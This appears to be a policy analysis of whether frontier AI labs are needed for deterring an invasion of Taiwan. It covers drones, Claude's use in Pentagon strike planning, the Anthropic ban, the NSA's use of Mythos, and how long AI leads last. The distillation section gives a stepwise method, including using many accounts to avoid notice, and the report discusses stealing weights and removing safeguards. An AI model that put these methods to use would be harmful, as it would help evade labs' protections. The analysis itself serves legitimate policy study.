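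The Pentagon has also asked for far more money. Its 2027 budget request includes $53.6 billion for drones and related work, of which $16.9 billion would buy uncrewed systems and $14.4 billion would buy defences against them (Oliverio, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, 2026). Hegseth expects the forces to have millions of attack drones "in years to come". Larger combat drones will take longer. The Air Force wants 500 of its first jet-powered model, meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, by 2032 (DefenseScoop, *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032*, 2026).

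### Taiwan's own programme

Taiwan's government planned to buy more than 200,000 aerial drones and over 1,000 drone boats, many of them made in Taiwan, with money from a special defence budget of NT$1.25 trillion (about US$39 billion) for 2026 to 2033. The opposition-led legislature capped that budget at NT$780 billion, according to *Taiwan expands drone defense plans as lawmakers boost funding support* (Chuang, 2026). *Taiwan revives NT$210 billion drone procurement plan amid industry hopes and concerns* (Liao, 2026) reports that in May the legislature also removed the items meant for Taiwanese industry and left only arms purchases.

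The cabinet tried again in June with a separate drone bill, but in August the legislature passed the opposition's version instead. That version allows spending of up to NT$240 billion in principle, and more if lawmakers agree, according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislature passes drone procurement bill with US$7.56 billion spending cap* (2026). The act became law in September, but Chuang (2026) warned in *Taiwan drone bill dispute leaves NT$240 billion procurement plan in limbo* that replacing the cabinet's bill had left the six-year purchasing plan uncertain.

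Taiwan has also ordered American drones. FlightGlobal reported in 2024 that Washington had cleared the sale of 291 Altius and 720 Switchblade loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target. The Switchblades are the small 300 model, which is useful against soldiers on a beach but not against a ferry.

Manpower, training and planning may limit Taiwan's forces more than money does. Pettyjohn and Campbell think the forces have serious weaknesses in all three, and could end up with the right equipment but no shared idea of how to fight with it.

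### Range, defences and Chinese factories

Many of the drones that the Pentagon is buying could not reach most of the hellscape. In the September trials, all 11 models that flew the long-distance test reached 15 km, up from only 24% of drones reaching 10 km in the first competition. But the outer layer of Pettyjohn and Campbell's plan starts at 40 km. Small drones also carry small warheads, which could wreck a landing craft, but wrecking a large ferry would probably take a missile or a drone boat with hundreds of kilograms of explosive.

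Short-range drones are still useful if they are on Taiwan when the war starts, because the invaders have to come within range. CNAS therefore suggested storing American drones on the island before a war, since flying them in during one would tie up scarce transport aircraft and expose those aircraft to attack. It acknowledged that this would carry a geopolitical risk, presumably because Beijing could see it as a provocation. Another option is to launch longer-range drones from ships. Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) shows an American one-way attack drone that took off from a small warship. Drones with enough range for the Pacific will cost more than Ukraine's, so the same budget will buy fewer of them.

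Chinese air defences and jamming would stop much of what the defenders launched. The war with Iran gives a rough idea of how much. Iran launched thousands of drones and missiles, and Foreign Affairs counts at least eight American aircraft destroyed or damaged, several radars hit and seven service members killed. That is a modest military result, although Iran spread its attacks over several countries. Ships move, unlike most of Iran's targets, but an invasion fleet cannot disperse as easily as aircraft can, and it would carry a limited supply of interceptors.

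China can also build drones, and its companies dominate the commercial market. CNAS treats Ukraine as a warning, because Ukrainian engineers kept inventing new ways to use drones but Russia adapted quickly and expanded production beyond what Ukraine could match. American manufacturers also have to cope with new rules that forbid them to use Chinese motors and batteries. CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025) adds that Chinese military researchers search American defence publications for weaknesses in US drone development, and that China could send its own swarms into the strait.

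A larger drone fleet would help China find missile launchers, attack troops near the beaches and keep American ships away. In *Countering the Swarm*, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) expect drones to be an unavoidable threat to American forces in any future war. But drones cannot carry an army across the strait, so China would still have to protect hundreds of ships. Taiwan does not need as many drones as China because the defenders only have to hit enough of those ships to stop the invasion.

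This weakens the link between deterrence and AI superiority. If large numbers of autonomous drones can deter an invasion, they could do so even if the two sides' AI were equally good, provided that Taiwan had enough drones and could keep them safe until the invasion fleet sailed. A better model on board would help, but in the illustrative calculation it would not make up for having too few drones.

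### Blockade instead of invasion

China might respond to a hellscape by choosing a different plan, much as Sadat did in 1973. Pettyjohn and Campbell discuss a quarantine or blockade to cut off Taiwan's trade and energy, and the seizure of small islands Taiwan holds off the Chinese coast. Neither would require a mass crossing of the strait under fire.

Taiwan imports nearly all its energy. In 26 blockade war games that CSIS ran for its 2025 study *Lights Out?*, natural gas was the first fuel to run short, within about ten days. Drones could attack Chinese ships that were stopping merchant vessels, but Taiwan or the United States might then have to fire the first shots. Once a blockade has begun, the task also changes from deterrence to compellence, which means making China lift it.

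Pushing China from invasion towards blockade would still be a gain. A blockade works slowly, which gives other governments time to respond, and it leaves Taiwan's government in place. It would also damage China's own trade. To prepare for one, Taiwan would mainly need fuel stocks, spare power stations and escorts for merchant ships, and drones would contribute only a little to these.

### Two arguments against relying on drones

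Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, argues in *America's Drone Delusion* (2025) that drone enthusiasts have learned the wrong lesson from Ukraine. He accepts that small drones cause up to 70% of casualties on some parts of the front, but attributes this to conditions that a Pacific war would not share: a front of more than 600 miles with few soldiers on it, two armies that had lost their best armoured units, and airspace that neither side controlled. Even in Ukraine, jamming and bad weather caused many Western drones to fail.

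Although China has the world's largest drone industry, Bronk observes that the country prioritises crewed aircraft, large warships and advanced missiles. He expects these to decide a war in the Pacific, and fears that the United States will lose its slim remaining edge in them if it spends too much on drones. In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the Pentagon would give up some traditional weapons to protect drone funding if Congress rejected a large spending bill (Smith 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*).

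Bronk argues convincingly that hundreds of thousands of short-range drones would not give the United States superiority over China. His argument is weaker against the hellscape concept, because its inner layers resemble Ukraine, with defenders on land shooting at attackers who have to come close. Pettyjohn and Campbell also rely on mines and anti-ship missiles, and CNAS's earlier study concluded that drones complement aircraft, artillery and missiles but do not replace them. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how to divide a budget. The CSIS games partly support Bronk, since their defenders ran short of long-range missiles first.

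Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who once commanded US forces in the Pacific, has argued in Foreign Affairs that China cannot conquer Taiwan and is unlikely to be able to soon. Others who reach similar conclusions cite the Chinese army's lack of combat experience, purges of its officers and the difficulty of the landing. An article in War on the Rocks replying to this group finds some validity in their arguments.

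If Blair is right and China's leaders agree with him, deterrence by denial already works and AI would add little. But Russia's leaders misjudged their chances in 2022, and China's could do the same. A visible force of drones around Taiwan might be worth having even if an invasion would fail without it, because an overconfident government would find it harder to overlook.

### How much AI the drones need

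Parts of the hellscape need very little AI. A sea mine can work with a simple sensor, and human pilots steered Ukraine's drone boats by satellite link. For attacks on ships, CNAS recommended cheap drones with "relatively simple autonomy" and expected most American drones to remain remotely piloted or semi-autonomous.

The need for AI grows as jamming gets worse. A drone without satellite navigation has to work out its position from motion sensors or by comparing what its camera sees with a stored map, which is harder over open water. Near the fleet, it has to find a ship in a camera, infrared or radar image and keep steering towards it. Small vision models can do this, and a ship on the sea is easier to pick out than a tank under trees.

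Choosing the right ship is more difficult. A drone that hits an escort or an empty decoy achieves much less than one that hits a ferry full of tanks. Bad weather, smoke and disguise would make mistakes more likely. Developers would need many images of Chinese vessels from different angles and in different conditions. For this task, good data and realistic tests probably matter more than a larger model.

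Coordination is the least mature part. In a true swarm, the drones would divide the targets among themselves, replace losses and adjust their timing without instructions from a pilot. The Congressional Research Service judged in 2025 that this would probably require further advances in AI, networking or both. The Pentagon chose seven companies to supply Replicator's software for autonomy and control. A simpler method may be good enough. Before launch, planners could assign each group of drones its own patch of sea and an arrival time, so the drones would not have to communicate with each other.

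None of these tasks requires a frontier model on board the drone. General models could be more useful on land, where they might help write and update the drones' software, detect from scattered intelligence that China is loading its ferries, or plan a raid that combines drones with scarce missiles.

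## Which military capabilities need frontier models, and which need frontier labs

The drones that might stop an invasion fleet need little from a frontier lab, but armed forces also use AI to sort intelligence, plan strikes, organise supplies, find flaws in software and help design weapons. The sixth premise, that the needed capabilities depend on frontier labs taking part, is far more plausible for some of these jobs than for others. The best evidence for it comes from cyber operations. Strike planning seems to need a good general model, though probably not the newest one or one from a particular company.

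### Eight capabilities compared

A simple test of the premise is whether a year-old or open-weight model could do the same job. If so, deterrence does not depend on the leading labs' next models, and may not depend on those labs at all. The answers in the last column are judgements based on how each task works, because public comparisons of old and new models on military work are scarce.

| Capability | What it adds to deterrence | What it runs on in 2026 | Would a year-old or open-weight model do? |
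|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance and navigation | Denial: more drones and missiles arrive despite jamming | Small models on board | Yes |
| Image recognition | Denial: finds ships and launchers in video and satellite pictures | Specialised vision models | Yes, with good training images |
| Swarm coordination | Denial: spreads the hits over more ships | Fixed rules and specialised control software | Probably |
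| Intelligence synthesis | Denial: earlier warning that an invasion force is gathering | General language models | Mostly, though newer ones should miss less |
| Targeting and strike planning | Denial: more of the invading force hit in the first days. Punishment: larger strikes at short notice | General language models inside a larger data system | Probably |
| Logistics | Denial: keeps distant forces supplied | Databases and planning software, with language models as assistants | Yes, for most of the work |
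| Cyber defence and offence | Denial: keeps the defender's networks running and disrupts the attacker's. Punishment: threatens the attacker's infrastructure | Frontier models, especially Claude Mythos | Often not |
| Weapons research | Either, but years later | Simulations, specialised scientific models and frontier models | Unclear |

Guidance, image recognition and most supply planning require a fairly fixed level of performance. Once a drone's model can recognise a ferry and steer into it, a far more capable model would sink few extra ships. The required level rises as the enemy improves its decoys and jamming, but engineers can often reach it with new training images or better sensors.

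Pruet and colleagues offer a reason why such tasks do not need a frontier lab. They conclude from the history of deep learning that it can solve any problem on which developers can measure success, given enough data and computing power. A drone maker can measure success by counting hits and misses. One breakthrough they describe, a 2012 image recognition network, had only eight layers and came from a team at the University of Toronto.

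Success is harder to measure in intelligence work. An analyst who wants to know whether China is preparing an invasion may have thousands of reports about ferry bookings, fuel deliveries and cancelled leave, most of them innocent. A general model can read all of them and point out the few that fit together. A newer model should make fewer mistakes, but older ones are already useful. According to Pruet and colleagues, AI could forecast world events about as accurately as experts by February 2026.

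Cyber operations are different because how capable a model needs to be depends on the opponent's model. Suppose a military network contains 100 flaws, and the defenders use their model to find and repair 90. That is an excellent result if the attacker's model finds none of the other ten, but if it finds five of them, the attacker can still get in. A defender with last year's model may therefore be little better protected than one with no model.

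A better model should also help in weapons research, where an early lead might bring further discoveries. But a new missile still has to be tested and produced, so this year's research will do little for deterrence next year. Pruet and colleagues estimate that AI chips in the United States could produce, in a single day, several times the text of all the books ever written. In February 2026 they thought that either AI was not yet capable enough to turn output on that scale into a new basis for national power, or nobody had found the right way to use it.

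A force with an older model can sometimes narrow the gap by spending more on computing. Since late 2024, models have been able to reason for longer before answering, and Pruet and colleagues note that many tasks a model fails at low effort become possible with more effort. It is uncertain how much this can help, and a rival with a newer model could do the same.

If an open-weight model is good enough for a task, the armed forces can manage without a frontier lab's help, but the model itself gives them no lead because China can download it too. Any advantage then has to come from better data, more weapons or better-trained people. So for the capabilities near the top of the table, the evidence against the sixth premise also counts against the idea that deterrence comes from superior AI models.

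### Language models in the Iran campaign

The 2026 war with Iran is the best-documented use of language models in a large air campaign. By then Palantir ran Project Maven's successor, the Maven Smart System, a data platform that contained Claude. *Prensa Libre's El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic (2026)*, which carries a BBC story, reports that the Pentagon used Claude in Maven to analyse intelligence data.

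President Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's products came on February 27, the day before the attack on Iran, and the armed forces could not comply at once. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Claude was therefore probably used in Maven throughout the main fighting, which ended on April 8. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military has confirmed using such tools in the conflict, with humans making the final decisions.

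Planning a strike involves choosing an aim point, matching it to a suitable weapon and aircraft, and fitting the flight in with hundreds of others. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports a statement by Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it with AI in four hours. If the 50 planners worked eight hours a day for ten days, the work has fallen from 4,000 hours to four.

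Sankar sells the system, and the saving comes from all of Maven, which combines data that officers once had to collect from separate sources. It is unknown how much of the saving comes from the language model. Speed also helps little if the targets are wrong, and one American strike during the war hit a school in Minab.

Judging by these figures, the United States could probably have fought much the same campaign without AI planning. It carried out more than 13,000 strikes in 39 days, or about 330 a day. At Sankar's old rate, 50 planners produce 1,000 strikes in 14 days, or about 70 a day, so some 230 planners could have kept up with the average pace. That is a lot of skilled officers, but the United States can find them. Missile stocks probably limited the campaign more than planning did.

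Fast planning should matter more in the defence of Taiwan than in strikes on Iran. Iranian factories and air bases don't move, so a plan made two weeks earlier may still be good. An invasion fleet crosses the strait in hours, and the defenders would have to keep reassigning a small stock of anti-ship missiles as ships moved, sank or turned out to be decoys. A staff that needed days to change its plan would be too late. A language model connected to good data could therefore help considerably with denial.

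Even so, it need not be the newest model. The versions of Claude that the armed forces used in March 2026 are now at least nine months old, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. A model roughly as capable as those open-weight models has therefore already helped to plan strikes in a war. According to Stan, Sankar also listed Nemotron, Nvidia's open-weight model, among those the Pentagon now uses. He did not say how much of the work it does.

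### Claude Mythos and the NSA

The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect American military networks, has made a stronger case for needing a frontier model. It uses Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker break into software. Finding them can serve defence or attack, because an agency can repair flaws in its own software and exploit those in a rival's.

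The NSA kept Mythos after the Pentagon banned Anthropic's products. *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, an August New York Times article by Sanger, Volz and colleagues (2026), gives the agency's reasons. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and patching vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's own systems would be far more difficult without Mythos. The agency was also in the middle of critical tests of whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks. A senior official who had recently left the government said shutting it down would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

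The defensive work supports deterrence by denial fairly directly. Chinese hackers have broken into American communications networks, water systems and power grids, in campaigns known as Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. If Chinese leaders expected to shut down American ports and military communications at the start of a war, they would think a quick victory more likely. Repairing the flaws they planned to use would make it less likely.

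Offensive cyber operations could disrupt the command of an invasion (deterrence by denial) or threaten Chinese infrastructure (deterrence by punishment). Their effect on deterrence is less certain. China can repair a flaw once it learns about it, so the NSA has good reason to hide what Mythos can do, but China is less likely to be deterred by capabilities it doesn't know about.

Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Mythos Preview, an early version, proves "beyond doubt" that AI models are now strategically important tools. The NSA's behaviour supports this, but a tool can be important to a spy agency without making an invasion less likely. Amodei was writing at least as much about the danger such models pose to banks and infrastructure as about their military value.

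The evidence has other limits. NSA officials were defending a tool they wanted to keep, and they said losing it would make their work much harder but not impossible. They also gave no public comparison with the best models from OpenAI or Google, which might have been nearly as good. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, which suggests that Anthropic is not the only lab whose models are very valuable to the NSA.

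### A model, a lab's help, or every lab

The sixth premise combines three claims that need different evidence. Deterrence might need a frontier model. It might also need a lab's active cooperation, which includes putting the model on classified networks, adapting it to military work and supporting its users. The most demanding claim is that deterrence needs every leading lab to take part.

The NSA's case is good evidence that cyber operations need a frontier model, and planners and analysts also benefit from a fairly recent one. The best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are closed, so the armed forces cannot run them unless the company supplies them. A military that needs the best model therefore needs some cooperation from the lab that built it.

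The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what this cooperation involved for Anthropic. The government vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a security clearance for top-secret work. Anthropic made separate models, called Claude Gov, for national security users, and these were available to the Pentagon through partner companies' platforms from March 2025. The models' terms of use allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, among other things.

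Adapting the model matters because commercial versions refuse some legitimate government requests. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into such refusals with the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. Officers who asked a commercial model about explosives or air defences would presumably be refused too.

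Once Claude Gov was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic had no access to the model and could not directly see how the Pentagon used it. A monitoring tool recorded risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic could not read the scores, and the tool could not interfere with the model. Anthropic's limits on use were purely contractual, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them.

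The military needs a lab's cooperation mostly when it installs a model and each time it wants a newer one. A deployed model can therefore keep working after the lab and the armed forces fall out, but it does not improve. This makes cooperation most important for capabilities that depend on having the newest model. A model that stays the same for a year may be good enough for strike planning, but in cyber defence it would soon be out of date if the attacker's model kept getting better.

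A government does not always need a lab's consent to use its model. Nvidia has already published Nemotron, so a government can use it without asking each time. Defence Secretary Hegseth also threatened to obtain Claude without Anthropic's restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. The law might force a company to hand over a model, but making reluctant engineers adapt it well would be harder.

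Labs can also help without supplying anything to the armed forces. Pruet and colleagues point out that early thinking about nuclear deterrence relied on technical information from nuclear scientists, and they want AI labs to similarly explain what their systems can and cannot do. A lab could do this for a democratic government while refusing to sell it a model for war planning.

### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

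The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic was close to an experiment on whether it needs every lab. After Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms in February, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This label lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts on the grounds that its products might expose the armed forces to spying or sabotage.

The government's conduct during the dispute suggests that it valued Claude highly. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives on February 24 that the model had "exquisite capabilities", but also that the department had many other vendors to choose from. The District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the department kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic after applying the label, and that by late August the government was still discussing work on Mythos in sensitive areas.

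The Pentagon also gave itself time to stop using Claude. On March 6 its chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the department wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, while forbidding other contractors to use the company as a subcontractor. The military was at war with Iran and apparently did not want to lose Claude immediately.

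In mid-July the Air Force warned many of the largest defense contractors that they would risk all their business with the Pentagon unless all software for their weapons and control systems was free of Anthropic's products by September 1. Sanger and colleagues report that within a month it told them to disregard the instruction for the time being.

The Pentagon made more progress with its own classified systems. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that about 90 percent of its classified AI work had moved to other suppliers. Maven had moved "months ago". On October 5 the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) relays the BBC's explanation that the Pentagon missed its original late-August target because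 Claude was part of so many systems.

At the start of December, the Pentagon no longer had Claude on its classified systems, but the legality of its ban was still unsettled. Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down the designation under one of them on August 27. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one, but delayed the effect of its decision, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed it as open in mid-November.

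### What the break cost

Officials who wanted the break say it did not disrupt operations. Sankar told CBS in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. Both men have an interest in this account. Michael wrote the memo that justified the label, and Palantir profits if customers believe they can change models easily. Users may also have preferred the newer ChatGPT partly because it was newer.

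The Pentagon took about seven months after the label to replace Claude in the last of its classified systems, even though several strong competitors wanted the work. This took engineers away from other work, and nobody has published how much was displaced. Most of the replacement took place after the main fighting with Iran had ended, so the armed forces did not have to change models in the middle of a heavy air campaign.

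Adding a model from an approved supplier can be much quicker. A Pentagon official told Sanger and colleagues that the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. It took longer to remove Claude from systems that other companies had built around it. A military that designed its software from the start to work with several models would probably lose weeks rather than months if one lab withdrew.

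The clearest interruption to important work affected the NSA. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that the government's own limits had stopped some of the agency's staff from using the latest version of Mythos. The White House then lifted its wider ban on foreigners' access to Mythos, and by August the NSA was using the model again.

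Other agencies faced uncertainty instead of a clear ban. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*, describe agencies clamouring for the model in June without any White House guidance on using it. The amount of work this delayed is unknown.

For everyday staff work, the choice of lab may matter less than how the Pentagon sets up the model. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems, because the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform did not let this official build agents or connect a model to an inbox. That is one person's estimate, but a twelvefold difference is larger than any gap between leading models that Michael or Sankar described.

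The break is good evidence against the claim that deterrence needs every lab. The Pentagon lost a supplier it had relied on heavily, but other labs took over the supplier's intelligence and planning work within months. A lab adds the difference between its model and the next best one the military can get, for as long as that difference lasts. The difference seems to have been small in strike planning. For cyber operations, the government let the NSA keep Mythos rather than find out how large the difference was.

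Having many labs is still useful as insurance. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake whatever one thinks of the dispute, because the leading company can change every month, or even every week, and the Pentagon's choice might fall behind. The NSA wants even wider access, which *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports in connection with the government's voluntary programme for testing new models. An agency that tests every model learns what attackers may soon be able to do, which is a reason to involve each lab even if the armed forces never use its product.

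The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic could affect how willing other companies are to help it. Seventeen former US officials supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing and warned that the ruling will "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). Some companies might avoid military work. Others might accept the government's terms; OpenAI, Google and xAI have continued to supply it.

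The experiment removed only one lab. If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all withdrew, the Pentagon would have to rely on the model versions it already had and on open-weight models such as Nemotron. Its drones would be largely unaffected, and its planners could probably manage for a year or more. The loss would affect the NSA much sooner, because Chinese labs would keep improving the models that search American networks for flaws.

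## How long a lead in AI models lasts

The third premise requires a lead that lasts long enough for armed forces to field the systems it makes possible. That depends on how quickly they can field them and how quickly rivals catch up. In most tests in 2026, the best Chinese models were about four to eight months behind the best American models, measured by public release dates.

A short lead can persist. If China stayed six months behind for ten years, the United States would always have the newer model. That would matter most in cyber operations, where each side's model competes with the other's.

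### Measuring the gap

Evaluators usually express a lead in months. They find the newest American model that the best Chinese or open-weight model can match, and count how long ago it came out.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took that day's best open-weight model and found the last date on which no other model was significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, compared with three in Epoch's October 2025 estimate. It rises to six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the model it is catching. In a separate comparison, Epoch found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

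The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) treats models like students taking an exam. Its method gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, so that

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

With this method, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested by April, was about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. Those eight months made a large difference in ability. On CAISI's published scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the newest American model, scored 1,260, which means that GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

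DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months. The choice of tests probably explains most of the disagreement. V4 Pro scored 90% on a public set of science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96%. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so public benchmarks tend to make trailing models look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models* finds the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

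In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and some observers concluded that China had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the leading American models at front-end coding, the building of the parts of a website that users see. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, wrote that K3 had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month American lead.

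Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested it together and found that it completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). When given 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, whereas the best American models did so about 20 times. China can evidently match the United States in one skill and be well behind in another, and hacking is the skill for which the armed forces most need a frontier model.

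Estimates for cyber operations in general are closer to those for overall ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months. The two groups use different tests, so the higher figure does not mean the gap grew in the autumn.

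All these measurements describe past leads, but a military planner wants to know how long a rival will take to match today's best model. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models can repeat the unusually large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. That month, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated that the best cyber capabilities of the time would be openly available within 12 to 18 months. In May, Amodei estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous ones, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

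Clark's estimate may prove too long. Epoch's October measure put the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 near the level of that spring's best closed models. A similar overall score does not mean it can match Mythos at finding new security flaws, but it can already do damage. Epoch's researchers used it to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

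### Ideas, people and open weights

A rival can learn a lot just by seeing that something is possible. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other labs had their own versions within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics nearly reproduced it within seven months, using limited public information.

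Labs catch up partly by copying and partly by independent rediscovery, and outsiders often cannot tell which. Labs read the same papers and hire each other's researchers, and a lab that knows a method exists can search for it with more confidence. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one lab pulls ahead with a new kind of model, and the others then work out how it did so and catch up. If that is right, an average lead of four months includes periods when the lead is much longer.

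Ideas also flow towards the leader. American labs can read DeepSeek's papers and pay researchers more. Epoch estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. A lab that learns a new method the day a rival releases it may still need about three months for a new training run, during which the rival keeps improving its own models.

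An open-weight release gives other countries a finished model rather than an idea. China seldom catches up this way because the best American models are closed, but other countries do. When a Chinese lab publishes its weights, Russia, Iran and North Korea can download the model. The United States could therefore be only months ahead of the models Iran can use, even if it is well ahead of those Iran can train for itself.

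### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, called the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. A lab might go about it as follows:

1. It buys ordinary access to the teacher, perhaps through many accounts to avoid attention.
2. It sends the teacher a large number of tasks and saves the answers, including any reasoning the teacher displays.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
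4. It adjusts the student's parameters until the student tends to produce the same answers.
5. It trains the student further by trial and error on tasks with checkable results.

The lab never needs the teacher's weights, and the fourth step is cheap. Elbaum cites a 2023 Stanford experiment that cost $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama model. The comparison understates the cost of distillation, because the Stanford team started with a finished Llama and paid only for the extra training.

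The student model also lacks some of the teacher's ability, especially if it is much smaller. DeepSeek's R1 model, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, solved 79.8% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition. A student distilled from it with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9%. Epoch guesses that distillation lets a lab reach broadly similar ability with several times less computing power, and that the reduction can be much larger for a narrow skill.

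Distillation takes surprisingly little data. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough to distill R1, and Epoch thinks MiniMax, another Chinese lab, may have collected 100 billion from Claude. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

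After Anthropic and OpenAI cracked down in 2026 on distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs, many Chinese developers turned to Google's models, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. A developer trying to catch up needs only one strong model to distill from, so a crackdown works poorly unless every leading lab takes part.

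Distillation might also explain why Kimi K3 was weak at hacking, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests. One plausible reason is that American labs train their public models to refuse requests for attack code, so a distiller can collect few examples. The distilled model would then learn the original's coding skill but not its skill at breaking into networks.

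### Stealing the weights

Theft of a model's weights would erase a lead faster than any other route. The thief gets the whole model with no loss of ability and can remove its safeguards. Unlike distillation, theft can also reach models that a lab has never released. A file of weights is not especially large. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model would fit on a single ordinary hard drive.

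For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what would most improve AI security. The experts' top choice was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging important AI assets. Tamper-resistant hardware for storing model weights also made the top ten. Some of the authors work for a company that sells security services to AI labs, but the concern about theft is reasonable, since one theft could erase a lead that cost billions of dollars.

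Stealing a model gives a rival the current version but not the team, training methods or data centres that will produce the next one. A rival that stole a model a year ahead of its own would be level for a while and then start to fall behind again, unless it learned enough from the theft to speed up its own research.

### The case that no lead will last

Scharre (2026) argues that the United States has no discernible advantage in drones or AI and will not be able to gain a lasting one. Commercial AI spreads quickly, and Chinese labs use distillation to make up for the chips they cannot buy. Scharre expected that within a few months China's military would have models as good as those the United States used against Iran.

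The measurements mostly support that forecast. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, roughly two months before the war began. Scharre goes too far in calling this essentially parity, because eight months makes a large difference on CAISI's scale, but a model that is clearly worse than the best can still be good enough to plan air strikes.

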